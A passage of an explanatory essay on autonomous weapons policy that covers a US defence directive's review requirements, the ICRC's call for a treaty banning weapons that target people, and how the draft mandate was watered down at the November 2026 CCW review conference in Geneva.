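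Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces receive them. The directive exempts some weapons that operators supervise, such as those that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent. A weapon must also complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it has to stop or ask the operator.

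These sensible requirements put judgement at several of the points where it can make a difference. But the directive is a policy that the department can change by itself, and whoever applies it has wide discretion over what "appropriate" means. Its definition of an autonomous weapon also doesn't cover an agent that assembles evidence for a human to approve. Davidovic notes that the department's AI strategy of January 2026 promotes agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

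### What the Red Cross wants to ban

The ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or have effects users can't predict. For other autonomous weapons, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026) calls for limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use. On 3 December, in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), the ICRC renewed its call to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

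The proposal would ban the quadcopters that Ukraine reportedly sent to kill everything in an area near Chasiv Yar. Phalanx could stay in service because it fires at missiles and aircraft. If the Zaporizhzhia drone's targets were propane tanks, a ban on targeting people would not cover it, but limits on where such weapons may operate could keep it out of a city. The proposal would not cover the Minab strike if a person chose the target.

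### Geneva, November 2026

States had a chance to start negotiating such a treaty at the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. In August the UN and the ICRC had jointly called for binding rules and said the conference offered "the clearest path available", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

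In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who plainly favours a treaty, gives a specific account of how the draft text changed. A clear majority began the week in support of negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the draft had become a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

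The experts now have a mandate to work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028. JURIST reports that states will decide whether to make it binding only after it has been drafted. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots criticised it as a diluted mandate that would delay a ban on anti-personnel weapons. The group counted 98 states as supporting or open to negotiating a binding instrument.

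Supporters of a treaty, led by a group that includes Austria, Brazil and Mexico, argue that the people who wrote the existing laws of war did not have automated targeting in mind. The ICRC adds that common rules would tell developers what they may build and save them from expensive redesigns. It also wants states to act before the weapons spread, as they did when they banned blinding lasers in 1995. That precedent is encouraging but limited, because armies could easily do without blinding lasers. Many now regard autonomy as the answer to jamming, which makes it much harder to give up.

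Russia maintains that existing law already governs these weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and has argued in earlier talks that autonomous functions can make attacks more precise and so spare civilians. Opponents of a treaty can also argue that compliance would be hard to verify, because a software update could allow a piloted drone to attack by itself, and an inspector looking at it from the outside would see no difference. A state that kept to the treaty might then face an enemy that only pretended to.

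The opponents are right that existing law applies, but it leaves much unsettled. States disagree about how sure an attacker must be of a target, and the ICRC and Sari disagree about whether a machine may carry out part of the duty to verify it. A ban on targeting people would settle these questions for the most dangerous cases, but it would also forbid some attacks that are now lawful. Compliance with any treaty would be hard to verify, though less so for limits that leave physical evidence; investigators in Zaporizhzhia, for example, reportedly read the target list from the drone's own computer.

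Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will have to negotiate them outside the CCW, where states also negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and five countries that border Russia have recently left the mine treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind its members and perhaps make the weapons less acceptable elsewhere, but the states doing most to develop them would probably not join at first.
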